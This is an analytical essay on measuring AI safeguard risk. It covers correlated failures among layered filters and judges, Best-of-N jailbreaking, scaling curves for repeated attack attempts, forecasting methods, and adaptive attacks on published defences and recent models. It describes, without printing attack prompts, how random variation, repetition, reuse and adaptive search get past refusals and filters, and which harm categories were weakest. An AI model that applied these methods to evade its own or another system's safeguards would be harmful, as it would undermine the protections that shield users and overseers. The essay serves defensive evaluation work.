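Most systems have several safeguards, and the usual advice is to add more. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests multiple independent, overlapping layers, so that if one fails, others still work. If failures are independent, layering greatly reduces the risk. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which a set of imperfect safeguards leaves a failure probability of one in ten billion, then examines whether real safeguards share failures.

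The effect of shared failures follows from a short derivation. Score layer A as 1 when it misses an attack and 0 when it stops it, and score layer B in the same way. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both layers miss, so the probability that both miss is the average of that product. The covariance of two quantities is, by definition, the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Rearranging gives

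P(both miss) = p_A × p_B + cov(A, B),

where p_A and p_B are the miss rates of the two layers.

If two layers each miss 1% of attacks and their misses have zero covariance, 0.01% of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 1% get past both and the second layer adds nothing. Correlation is covariance rescaled to have a maximum of 1, and it shows how quickly the second layer's benefit disappears between these extremes.

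| Correlation between the layers' misses | Attacks that both miss | Expected breaches in 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11 |
| 0.4 | 0.41% | 41 |
| 1 | 1% | 100 |

A correlation of only 0.1 makes the risk eleven times the product of the two layers' miss rates. Even then, the second layer stops about nine in ten of the attacks that the first one misses.

Theory leads us to expect positive covariance, even when separate teams build the layers. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) studied critical programs that several teams write separately so that one version can cover for another's mistakes. They let θ(x) stand for the share of all possible programs that would fail on input x. Two programs chosen independently both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this equals the square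 of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ. The programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose two layers both stop the same 98% of attacks, and each misses half of the remaining 2%, the hard attacks. Each layer then misses 1% of all attacks, and multiplying those rates suggests that both miss 0.01%. But even if the layers behave independently on every hard attack, both miss a quarter of them, which is 0.5% of all attacks, or fifty times as many. When one layer misses an attack, that attack is more likely to be a hard one, so the other layer is more likely to miss it too.

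Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams develop by different methods. Each method then has its own θ, and the covariance between the two θs replaces the variance. If the attacks that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, considered negative covariance possible in principle but saw no way to justify assuming it for a real system.

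An experiment with ordinary software confirmed that failures coincide. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-warning program without consulting one another, then ran every program on a million random test cases. Each program was right more than 99% of the time, but two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. Redundancy still helped, as Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs deciding by majority vote were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs.

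Another reason AI safeguards can fail together is that many are language models with similar training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models from one leaderboard on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

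Most of those models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six leading models judged which of two answers was better, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.44. Using judges from different companies barely helped. Statisticians treat *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r* as equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.44, six judges are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above 1/0.44, or about 2.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' errors on estimation problems, which makes 30 answers equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models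 classifying software were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

These studies measured ordinary mistakes, whereas *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured failures under attack. It tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, with 100 harmful requests and an attacker that tailored its attacks to each safeguard in turn. For pairs that excluded the strongest safeguard, the correlation between which requests got past one safeguard and which got past the other ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations do not by themselves show that the safeguards shared a weakness, because two runs of the same attack with no safeguard present had a correlation of 0.62. Some requests were easier to get answered than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, and allowing for this removed 71% of the association.

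Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment also shows why an operator cannot combine separate layer scores into a score for the whole system. A tailored attack that gets past one layer may fail against another, and layers that alter the input change what later layers receive. Estimates from layers tested one at a time were lower than the success rate against the assembled system wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell. Most of the protection came from one safeguard, a separate model that classifies harmful text, which cut the success rate from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. Against a different attack method with a thirtieth of the search budget, the classifier let through 19%.

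### Layers of different kinds

A defender of layering could reply that these safeguards were too similar. A content filter and a limit on permissions should share fewer causes of failure, because the filter classifies text by its meaning, while the limit, such as a rule that the assistant may not email outside addresses, applies regardless of the text.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports a test of safeguards on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which should be blocked. Four AI judges assessed each action, as did a layer of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the action's text. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. When one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the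 time. The rule layer missed 13.4% on its own, but it and one of those judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

The same study shows that a layer's own score is a poor guide to what it adds to the system. Extra rules for cloud computing reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, on a stricter count that treats referral to a human as a miss. But the extra rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through.

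Yang does not claim that the rules and judges are independent. There were too few data to establish this, and the rule layer missed 53% of one set of actions that the rules did not cover well. More importantly, nobody adapted the actions to get past the rules. An attacker who knows the rules' patterns can avoid them, and the combined miss rate rises to that of the judge alone.

A permission limit is harder to evade than a filter that matches text patterns, because rewording an attack doesn't give the assistant new permissions. But the limit stops only the actions it forbids. Suppose 800 of 1,000 hostile emails ask the assistant to write to an outside address, which it isn't permitted to do, and the other 200 ask for something it may do, such as putting a bad link in a reply. A content filter misses 10 of the 1,000. If its misses are spread evenly, 2 attacks get past both the filter and the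 limit. If all 10 are among the 200, perhaps because those emails look most like ordinary work, all 10 get through. An attacker who learns about the limit can also make every email ask for a permitted action, so that only the filter can stop them.

The reply is therefore right about the forbidden goals. If the limit works as intended, attackers have no chance of achieving those goals, however often they try. A filter with a 1% miss rate can't guarantee that. The limit adds no protection for the permitted goals, so the operator should estimate their risk from the filter's results on those goals alone. Even for forbidden goals, one administrator's mistake could disable both layers. Littlewood and colleagues raised a similar doubt about industrial systems whose backups work on different physical principles, and concluded that any claim of low correlation between design faults needs positive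 evidence.

### What would support a claim of independence

A developer who claims that two layers fail independently should publish a table of joint failures. The invented table below covers 10,000 attacks.

| | Layer B stopped the attack | Layer B missed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Layer A stopped the attack** | 9,840 | 60 |
| **Layer A missed the attack** | 60 | 40 |

Each layer missed 100 attacks, so the developer could truthfully say that each one blocks 99%. But 40 attacks got past both layers, when we would expect only one if the layers failed independently. Each layer would score 99% whether that number were 1 or 100.

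To fill in the table, the developer has to run both layers on every attack. Ordinary logs are not enough, because an attack blocked by the first layer usually never reaches the second. Seven layers have 128 combinations of catches and misses, so it is simpler to publish one row per attack with every layer's result. Each row should also identify the goal and the template or strategy, so that readers can see whether the 10,000 attacks are really copies of a few hundred. Referrals to a human should be recorded separately, because five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether he counted them as catches or misses.

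Confirming a low joint failure rate takes a lot of testing. By the rule of three, a developer would need to run about 30,000 independent attacks, with none getting past both layers, to show with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is no more than 0.01%. Since an attacker will look for inputs that get past every layer, the developer should also report a result for attacks aimed at the complete system.

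### Many companies, one model

Suppose 1,000 companies use assistants that run on the same model, and each has a 2% chance of a breach in a given month. If the breaches are independent, about 20 companies are breached each month, and rarely more than 30. If an attack works either on all of them or on none, no company is breached in 98% of months, and all 1,000 are breached at once in the other 2%. Each company's risk is 2% either way, but the two cases are very different for the model's developer and for an insurer, whose premiums may comfortably cover 20 claims a month but not 1,000 in a day. But a shared model also lets the developer learn from the first victim and fix the weakness for everyone.

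Attacks found on an older model can work on newer ones, as in Anthropic's browser tests, and the reverse also happens. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI took attacks that its automated attacker had found in training and replayed them against other GPT versions. They succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. A company that delays an upgrade may be vulnerable to attacks developed against a newer model.

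Spreading companies across different models should reduce the danger, but probably by less than if the models failed independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% or so expected if the rankings were independent. Neither result shows that an attack on one company's model will work on another's. Researchers can establish that only by replaying attacks, as some competitions have done.

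Products from different vendors may run on the same model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one sold by the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. An operator who buys an assistant from one vendor and a filter from another should ask both vendors which model their product uses.

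## Experiments with many random attempts

Most research into repeated random attempts builds on an experiment by Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. The success rates they reported are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones they attacked. Their findings about how success rates rise with more attempts still matter for estimating risk, and later researchers have reused their requests and attack to test ways of forecasting the results of a large attack from a small test.

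### The 2024 experiment

The researchers used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench as goals and made up to 10,000 attempts at each. Each attempt randomly changed the surface of the request while keeping it intelligible, without using the results of earlier attempts. A language model judged the responses, and the researchers stopped attempting a goal once it flagged a success. Because a judge's mistakes accumulate over so many attempts, the researchers read every flagged response themselves. They counted a response as a success if it contained information relevant to the harmful request, even if that information was incomplete.

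Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help on one of the 159 goals (0.6%) when given a single plain request for each. The attack succeeded on 41% of the goals within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 50% within 100 attempts, which cost $9, and 89% within 10,000. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate rose from 0% with one plain request to 50% with the attack. However, the researchers had switched off an optional safety filter for Gemini, arguing that a real attacker would do the same.

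The goals clearly differed in difficulty, as the beta model assumes. The researchers ranked them by the number of attempts each took and compared the rankings for different models. The rank correlations were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, so a goal that was hard to achieve on one model was usually hard on the others. The exception was a version of Llama with extra training against harmful output, whose ranking correlated with the others at only 0.3 to 0.5. The attack achieved 52% of the goals on that model and 94% on an ordinary Llama model.

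The researchers stopped trying each goal at the first flagged response, which saved money but made the final success rates somewhat too low. If they later rejected that response, they counted the goal as a failure, although another attempt might have worked.

The rates for smaller numbers of attempts are probably too high, because the researchers estimated them by repeatedly drawing the recorded attempts at each goal in random order. If the first success on a goal came at attempt 400, a random order puts it among the first 100 attempts a quarter of the time. The goal therefore adds a quarter of a success to the estimate for 100 attempts, even though none of its first 100 attempts worked. Goals achieved within 100 attempts still count in full, so the reordering can only raise the estimate. For a goal with a 1% chance of success per attempt, this method gives an average of 85% after 100 attempts,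 when the true figure is 63%.

### Varying an input and repeating it

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so an attacker can repeat the same request and hope for a different answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at a temperature of zero the model almost always picks the likeliest word.

Hughes and colleagues compared varied requests with plain repetition, using 500 attempts per goal. Varied requests worked on 24% to 68% of the goals, depending on the model, or 3.5 to 22 times as many as plain repetition. At a temperature of zero, plain repetition gained almost nothing. The varied attack still worked, though its success rate on text fell by between less than one percentage point and 28 points, depending on the model. Setting the temperature to zero therefore removes only part of the randomness that the attacker exploits.

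An example shows why variation can help an attacker so much. Suppose nine in ten variants of a request never work on a model, and the remaining variants each work 10% of the time. A randomly chosen variant then has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who tries 100 different variants succeeds 63% of the time. One who picks a single variant and repeats it 100 times succeeds only about 10% of the time, because the chosen variant is usually one that never works. Both attackers average one success, so this is the same difference that arises between spreading attempts over many goals and concentrating them on one.

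In this example, a variant that has worked once works again 10% of the time, ten times the average rate. The real experiment showed a similar pattern. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful inputs again, they got harmful responses about 20% of the time, according to the paper's introduction. In the detailed results, the rate was 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. Among the text models, it ranged from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

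These inputs were unreliable, but they still succeeded far more often than a fresh attempt at a typical goal. An attacker who reuses the ones that work can expect to succeed much more often than the average rate suggests. The unreliability can also mislead defenders. On GPT-4o, successful inputs worked again 24% of the time, so an engineer who replays one to check a fix will see a refusal about three times in four even if nothing has changed. Ten replays would all fail about 6% of the time, and more often if some inputs are less reliable than others.

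Plain repetition works better on some systems than it did in the 2024 experiment. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Repeating the plain request worked on 52 of them, and random surface changes worked on 89. Nguyen and colleagues also repeated unchanged requests, and their result depended heavily on the judge. The success rate was 100% with a check that only looked for refusal phrases, 50% with a language model that assessed the answers, and about 42% in an informal review by the researchers. Nguyen and colleagues leave open how many of the additional successes are real rather than incoherent text that the judge accepts. Even with the lowest figure, one refusal is poor evidence that a model will refuse the same request next time.

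A safeguard's decision can itself vary randomly between attempts. Zhang and colleagues tested SAGE, a published defence that instructs a model to assess a request and then answer or refuse it within one response. They sent a fixed rewording of each request 100 times. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack reached 59 of 100 goals at the normal temperature and 16 at a temperature of zero. Without any defence, the same change reduced the number only from 96 to 83. Most of the attacker's gain from repetition against SAGE therefore came from random variation in the safeguard's decisions.

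SelfDefend, another published defence, uses a separate model for screening and runs it at a temperature of zero. The attack reached 21 goals against it when the main model ran at the normal temperature, and 13 when that model also ran at zero. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping screening separate from answering and making it deterministic, so that the same input always gets the same verdict. The evidence is good for the three small models they tested, but on the larger Llama 3.3 70B the difference between the two defences was within the margin of error. They also did not measure how often a separate screen would block harmless requests.

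### Attempts that are really one attempt

The formulas for repeated attempts assume that each attempt is a new chance to succeed. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their own data violated this assumption. Their fixed rewording produced exactly one input per goal, and they had set the target model's temperature to zero. The 100 recorded attempts at each goal were therefore copies of a single attempt, apart from tiny numerical differences in how the server processed them. Each response looked normal, so reading them would not have revealed the problem. The researchers raised the temperature for every attack and reran all the experiments.

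As a check, they now recommend counting the distinct responses for each goal, taking the median over the goals and dividing it by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means that the system produced a new response almost every time. For 100 attempts, a result near 0.01 suggests that the tester counted one attempt 100 times. In the repaired experiments, the result was between 0.97 and 1.00 for the main comparisons.

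A low result can also have a harmless explanation. A filter that blocks an attack usually returns the same standard refusal, so a very effective filter produces few distinct responses. After a low result, the tester should therefore look at the inputs and settings before discarding any data.

A test in which every attack fails is weaker evidence of security if the attempts are copies of one another, just as a record of no successful attacks is weaker evidence if the attacks reused templates. If 100 attempts at each of 100 goals all fail, but the attempts at each goal are copies, the tester has 100 independent results instead of 10,000.

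Attempts can pass the check without being independent. Zhang and colleagues compared two sets of inputs, one varied by random character changes and the other by paraphrasing. Both sets typically contained 100 different texts for each of 100 goals. One filter let through at least one text for 93 goals in the character-change set and 67 in the paraphrase set. For another filter, the counts were 53 and 86. Whether a changed text counts as a new attempt therefore depends on which differences the filter responds to. The same problem arises when automated attackers reuse a few strategies in thousands of wordings, and counting distinct texts will not detect it.

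### Forecasting a large attack from a small test

Running 10,000 attempts at every goal is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict the result from fewer. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to their results for up to 1,000 attempts and extended it to 10,000 for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts differed from the final success rates by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for models with high final rates. The random reordering of attempts may be part of the reason, because it raises the early part of the curve and makes later growth look slower.

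Feng and colleagues ask for less data, predicting the success rate after 1,000 attempts per goal from only 100. They first estimate the exponent *a* of the beta model. They then start from the success rate measured after *n* attempts and extend it to *k* attempts:

ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/k)^a.

If 40% of the goals remain after 100 attempts and the exponent is 0.3, the formula multiplies 40% by (100/1,000)^0.3, or about 0.5. It predicts that 20% of the goals will remain after 1,000 attempts, a success rate of 80%. The forecast starts from the measured rate and uses the beta model only for the growth after the first 100 attempts, so it is less sensitive to a poor fit on the easier goals.

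The researchers tested this on the same 159 requests, with three attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. The average error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k, had an average error of 12.04 points, and its forecasts were never too high.

The errors varied across combinations. The forecast's largest error came from random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini under one of the judges, where the true rate was 88.6%, the forecast was 82.5%, and the simpler method predicted 67.0%. One attack succeeded on every goal against Llama under one judge, and both methods predicted this perfectly. Such easy cases lower both methods' average errors. For the four combinations that used random text changes, the average error was 2.8 points for the forecast and 19.0 for the simpler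 method.

The method also works with smaller tests. With 50 attempts per goal instead of 100, the average error for 1,000 attempts was 2.3 points. Cutting the number of goals to 80 raised the error from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and cutting it to 40 raised the error to 2.9. The error also grew when the number of attempts varied from goal to goal, as it would in an operator's logs.

Feng and colleagues can also use the formula in reverse to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. From 200 attempts per goal, they predicted that random text changes would achieve 95% of the goals on Llama after 466 attempts, and the true number was 484. In two other cases, they predicted 382 attempts when the true number was 320, and 197 when it was 223.

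### Rankings that change with the number of attempts

Attacks' success rates rise at different speeds with more attempts, so the attack that does best in a test with one attempt per goal may not be the most dangerous. Feng and colleagues compared random text changes with ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write attacks, against GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM did better with one attempt, but random text changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, random text changes had reached 93% of the goals and ADV-LLM had reached 75%. Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of the attempts.

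Combining methods can change the curve again. Hughes and colleagues added a second published technique to their random variation, one that worked on only 6.3% of the goals on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when used alone. The combined attack reached 74% with 274 attempts per goal, while random variation alone needed about 6,000. A developer therefore can't work out the combined curve from separate measurements of each method.

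The same problem affects comparisons of defences. Zhang and colleagues attacked Gemma 2 9B, another small open model, with 100 attempts at each of 100 goals. With SAGE in place, 99.8% of the attempts failed, compared with 95.6% for LlamaGuard 3, a separate filter. LlamaGuard 3 allowed 444 successful attempts, about 19 times as many as the 23 that SAGE allowed, but attacks succeeded on 10 goals with LlamaGuard 3 and on 12 with SAGE.

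This evidence favours SAGE for an operator who suffers the same loss from every successful attempt. If only the first success on each goal does damage, the two defences performed about equally, because a difference of two goals in 100 could easily be due to chance.

SAGE also shows how much the result can depend on which attack the tester repeats. Against three small models without a defence, random character changes reached between 62 and 92 of 100 goals. With SAGE in place, they reached 3, 0 and 0, but repeating the fixed rewording 100 times reached 67, 22 and 15, although a single attempt worked on fewer than 5% of goals on average. A developer who tested only random character changes might have concluded that repeated attempts were no longer a concern.

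Some of those successes would have been of little use to an attacker. When Zhang and colleagues used a language model to grade the harmful responses, they found specific, usable help for only 24, 8 and 1 of the goals. Hughes and colleagues also counted incomplete information as a success, although they describe most of their successful jailbreaks as comprehensive. An operator who wants to estimate harm needs to know how useful a response had to be to count as a success.

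### The dispute over the curve's shape

A forecast far beyond the tested number of attempts depends on the shape assumed for the curve. Hughes et al. and Feng et al. both expect the share of unachieved goals to fall as a power law in the number of attempts. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that this share can fall much faster under a strong attack.

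They compared plain harmful requests with requests to which they had added text designed to weaken the model's refusal. (They call this prompt injection, but the attacker is the user, so it is a form of jailbreak.) For plain requests, the share of goals left after *k* attempts followed a power law, C × k^(−ν). With the added text, weaker models followed

C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk).

The last factor makes the decline exponential once *k* is large, a change the researchers call a crossover from polynomial to exponential growth. The exponential rate, μ, depends on the hardest goals. If some goals have success probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law continues. If even the hardest goal has a 1% chance per attempt, μ is about 0.01 and at most 0.99^k of the goals remain after *k* attempts, or about 37% after 100 and 0.7% after 500. By this explanation, a strong attack leaves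 no goals that are nearly impossible. Llama 3.2 3B showed the faster decline, while a stronger model, which the researchers call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law even with the added text.

Biroli disputes both parts of this picture. He finds that the exponent drifts upwards, so there is no fixed power law. He attributes the crossover to the limited number of requests in the tests, the hardest of which eventually dominates the curve. For a small Qwen model, a lenient judge's verdicts implied that this would start at around 100 attempts. When a stricter judge scored the same responses, Biroli's model put the start at about 20,000, beyond the end of the experiment. Changing only the judge can therefore move the apparent crossover by a factor of 200.

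The finite-set argument holds for any list of requests, so it must apply to Halder and colleagues' data, but Biroli has not shown that it explains their result. His experiments used random noise and random text changes, and he says that his model does not cover attacks that improve their text step by step, which Halder and colleagues used to write the added text. A set with too few hard requests would produce the same curve as an attack that leaves no hard requests. Repeating the attack on larger and larger sets of requests could separate the two explanations. If the crossover comes later each time, the size of the set is responsible. If it settles at a fixed number of attempts, Halder and colleagues are right that even the hardest goals have a minimum success probability.

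In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran propose a third shape, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. They fit it across four types of attack, measuring the attacker's effort in computing operations instead of attempts so that they can compare methods that use very different amounts of computing per attempt. This curve doesn't directly contradict the others, because an attack may use more computing to improve a single attempt as well as to make more attempts.

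The dispute matters little for expected breaches, since most successes come from goals that attackers achieve early. It matters much more to an operator whose main concern is a single very hard goal. Suppose 10% of goals remain unachieved after 1,000 attempts each. With a fixed exponent of 0.5, about 3% would remain after 10,000 attempts. If every remaining goal instead had at least a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, almost none would remain by then.

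### How far researchers have tested the forecasts

The best evidence about the shape comes from forecasts that researchers checked against attempts they had not used for fitting.

| Method | Attempts per goal used | Attempts per goal predicted | Models | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, power law | 1,000 | 10,000 for text, 7,200 for images and audio | Commercial and open models of 2024 | 4.6 percentage points in the success rate |
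| Feng and colleagues, beta model | 100 | 1,000 | GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B | 1.66 percentage points in the success rate |
| Biroli, drifting exponent | 100 | 10,000 | Two Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters | A factor of about 1.2 in the share of goals left |

Halder and colleagues report how well their formula fits the data they collected, but no forecast of this kind.

Biroli also tested a beta model on his data. Its predictions of the share of goals left were off by a typical factor of 1.7 on the smaller Qwen model and almost 2 on the larger, compared with about 1.2 for his own model, which he fitted to a lot of data (300 responses for each varied input). On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and diverged only when fewer than one goal in 1,000 remained, which is less than half a goal in a test of 400. On the larger one,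 they diverged sooner, within a few hundred attempts. His forecasts also held up on goals he had left out of the fit, which makes it less likely that he had overfitted his model to one list.

A beta model worked less well for Zhang and colleagues. They allowed for a share of impossible goals and fitted the model to 100 attempts per goal against SAGE. For Llama 3.1 8B, it gave a success rate of 55.3% at 100 attempts, compared with a measured 67.0%. Its forecast for 1,000 attempts was 64.5%, still below the rate measured at 100. They rightly drew no conclusion from it. Their fitting procedure differed from Feng and colleagues' method, which starts from the measured rate and so cannot produce this error. Forecasters should first check that the fitted curve reproduces the data it was fitted to.

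A more serious limit for present-day systems is that the tests covered models on which most attacks eventually worked. In Feng and colleagues' 12 combinations, the true success rate after 1,000 attempts was at least 72%, and in ten of them it was above 87%. Small errors at such high rates don't show that the method would be accurate for a system on which attackers reach only a few goals.

The short formula applies only when *n* is large compared with the second beta parameter, *b*. Suppose, for example, that the success probabilities follow a Beta(0.1, 700) distribution, with an average of about one in 7,000. A test with 100 attempts at each of 159 goals would produce about two successes in 15,900 attempts. The exact success rates are 1.3% after 100 attempts and 8.5% after 1,000. The short formula predicts 21.6% after 1,000, even with the correct exponent, because 100 is much smaller than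 700. Feng and colleagues remove this error by adding *b* + (*a* − 1)/2 to each number of attempts in the formula. But the tester would still have to estimate both parameters from about two successes, so the forecast would have a very wide margin of error.

GPT-4.1-mini, the newest model in the forecasting tests above, dates from April 2025. More recent systems can have much lower single-attempt success rates. Anthropic reported that prompt injections against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. If all goals were equally hard and attempts were independent, the rate within 15 attempts would be about 3%. The lower reported rate is consistent with some goals being harder than others, but two data points are too few to predict the rate after 1,000 attempts.

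## Experiments with attackers who learn, and developers' multi-attempt tests

The attackers in the random-attempt experiments did not adjust to the results of earlier attempts. A person who gets a refusal usually tries to work out what caused it, and automated attackers can do the same. This makes a real attack harder to forecast from a test, because the chance of success on the next attempt depends on the results of earlier ones.

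### How learning changes the calculation

For any attacker, let h_i be the chance that attempt *i* succeeds given that all earlier attempts failed. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is then

1 − (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_k).

This formula is exact, whatever the attacker does. If every h_i equals *p*, it reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^k. If goals differ in difficulty and the attacker doesn't learn, the h_i values fall over successive attempts, because each failure is evidence that the goal is hard. An attacker who learns from failures can make the h_i values rise.

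Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success on each of the first 50 attempts, then works out what a filter detects and has a 20% chance on each attempt after that. The chance of at least one success within 60 attempts is 94%, compared with 45% if the chance per attempt had stayed at 1%. A tester who stopped after 50 attempts would have had no warning of the jump.

A static test therefore gives no upper bound on the risk from an attacker who learns. It bounds the success probability only for attacks like the ones it replays, and the attacker can try others. In an extreme case, a filter that blocks only exact copies of 10,000 known attacks would have a 0% attack success rate when a tester replayed them, but it would miss any copy with a word changed.

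The upper bound from the mathematics of repeated attempts also fails when attackers learn. Without learning, ASR@*k* can't exceed the value the formula gives for the average success probability. But if an attacker breaks every goal on exactly the 200th attempt, the attempt-level rate is 0.5%. For that rate, the formula gives 63% after 200 attempts, while the true figure is 100%.

Learning from a success raises the expected number of breaches without changing the chance of at least one. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, can expect one breach and has a 63% chance of at least one. If the attacker reuses the first attack that works, and it keeps working half the time, the expected number rises to about 184. The chance of at least one is still 63%, because reuse begins only after the first breach. Quickly blocking that attack prevents most of the extra breaches,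 but it doesn't stop an attacker who is still learning from failures.

### Replayed attacks and adaptive ones

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. This early government test measured how new attacks and repeated attempts affect the success rate of prompt injections against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already available for the test worked 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks, the strongest of which worked 81% of the time on the same model.

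The institute also repeated each attack 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had a 57% chance of success on every task, three attempts would have raised the rate to 92%, and 25 would have made success practically certain. Those attacks must therefore have had almost no chance of succeeding on some tasks, however often the testers repeated them. The model is long out of date, but the result illustrates that repeating an attack is different from improving it, and a test may do only one of them.

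*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Some of the attacks relied on access to a model's internals that an ordinary customer doesn't have, so the 90% figure doesn't predict how often attacks would succeed against a commercial product. But readers could learn very little from the near-zero scores about what a determined attacker could do. Anthropic cites this paper when it explains why it no longer relies on static benchmarks alone.

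Newer models are much better at resisting replayed attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* compares several kinds of jailbreak on the same 7,826 harmful requests. It covers Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and, in a later round, Claude Fable 5.1. One kind applied six fixed disguises to every request. Another reworded each request once to make it more persuasive, without feedback from the target model. The strongest used an attacking model that tried several rewordings, kept the promising ones and revised them based on the target's responses.

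| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, share of attempts | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Fixed disguises, largest possible share of goals | 1.0% | 0.2% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, share of goals | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search, share of goals | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The second row corrects for a difference in units. The study counts each disguised request as one attempt, but it also counts a whole adaptive search as one attempt, although a search sends the model several inputs. Comparing the published rates directly makes the search look 50 times as effective as the disguises against Opus 4.8. But the disguises' 80 successes covered at most 80 different goals, while the search succeeded on 667. Counted by goal, the search was at least eight times as effective against Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as effective against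 Fable 5. A developer who tested Fable 5 only with fixed disguises would still have badly underestimated the model's exposure.

It is less clear how much of the gap comes from learning. About half of the search's successes against the two Fable models came at the first step, before the attacker had much feedback to learn from, though the counts behind that share don't quite match the study's totals for confirmed jailbreaks. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewording did almost as well as the full search, so a better first attempt may explain as much of the gap as adaptation does. In either case, the results from the fixed disguises did not indicate how well the search would do.

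The success rates also depend on how often each model answered. Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the persuasive rewordings and searches, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the searches that drew an answer, the success rates were close, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's lower overall rate is still the right one for an operator to use, since an empty response does no harm. But much of that advantage depends on the model continuing to return empty responses, and an attacker who got answers more often could remove it.

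Attacks also succeeded far more often in some categories than on average. Across the searches and persuasive rewordings combined, 8.19% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but the rate was 45.6% for requests about psychological manipulation. Opus 4.8's worst category was phishing and ransomware, where 26.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with none on Fable 5.1. The weak spots differed considerably between these models from a single developer, whereas in the 2024 random-attempt experiment a goal that was hard to achieve on one model was usually hard on the others.

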